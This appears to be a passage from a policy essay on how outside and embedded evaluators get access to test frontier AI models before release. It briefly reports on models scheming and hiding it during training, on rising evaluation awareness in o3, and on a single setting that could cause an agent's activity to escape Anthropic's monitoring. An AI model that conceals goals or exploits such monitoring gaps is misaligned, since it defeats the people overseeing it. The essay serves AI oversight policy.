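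With rolling access, the developer shares checkpoints throughout training, so testers can learn about the model as it improves and avoid the rush before launch. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint won't be enough to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own. A model might show signs of scheming halfway through training and then learn to hide them, so Apollo wants outsiders to study the earlier checkpoints and the training itself. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it plans to offer such assessments, but there is some independent reason to look at earlier versions. During part of the training of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it was being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%, according to research that Charnock and colleagues cite.

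Sharing checkpoints needn't delay a launch, since testers can work while training continues. It also makes the final retest quicker, because testers have already done the setup and most of the elicitation. In the 30-day plan above, those two steps take eight of the 20 weekdays. However, rolling access demands testers' time steadily and exposes more of the developer's methods. The final version also still needs its own test, because a model can change in the last week.

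Evaluators who work inside the company, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow, can find problems that outside tests would probably miss. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. The researcher found that changing a single setting could cause an agent's activity to be misclassified, making Anthropic much less likely to monitor it. METR said this would have been hard to discover without specific knowledge of the company's systems.

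Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators stay permanently, much as the US nuclear regulator keeps at least two inspectors at each power plant. Permanent evaluators can investigate a surprising result without asking for an extension. But they may grow too friendly with the staff they assess, so the paper suggests that their colleagues outside the company review their findings. These assessments mainly concern how a company uses and controls its own AI. The paper does not cover tests of the final version before release, since those usually need only ordinary access to the model. A government that relied on embedded evaluators would still need time to run The Last Ones before release.

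The remaining alternative is to make release depend on completed tests instead of a date. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that evaluators record four things before anyone decides whether to deploy a model: the harms they will look for, how rare a failure they want to be able to detect, how they will sample the model's behaviour, and which results would change the decision. For The Last Ones, evaluators might plan 42 runs on the release version and a review of every successful attack. The developer could launch once the evaluators had finished and the results met the agreed standard, whether that took two weeks or six.

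This approach fits the first premise best because it requires the tests to be finished, rather than setting a number of days that may not be enough. It also gives developers a reason to raise their rate limits and fix broken connections quickly, since both would bring the launch closer. Under a fixed period, they would gain nothing by doing so. Handing over the final version at the start would also allow an earlier launch, because the team could skip the retest and finish the plan above in 16 weekdays instead of 20.

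Its main weakness is that the testers control the pace. An understaffed institute could hold up a launch for months, and a hostile government could do so on purpose. Charnock and colleagues suggest a maximum duration for assessments that otherwise run until they are complete. Developers could also press for an easy plan with ten runs instead of 42, so a short minimum would still be a useful safeguard. One workable rule would combine a published list of tests, at least a week with the final version, and a limit of perhaps 60 days, after which the developer could release the model unless a court or regulator stopped it.
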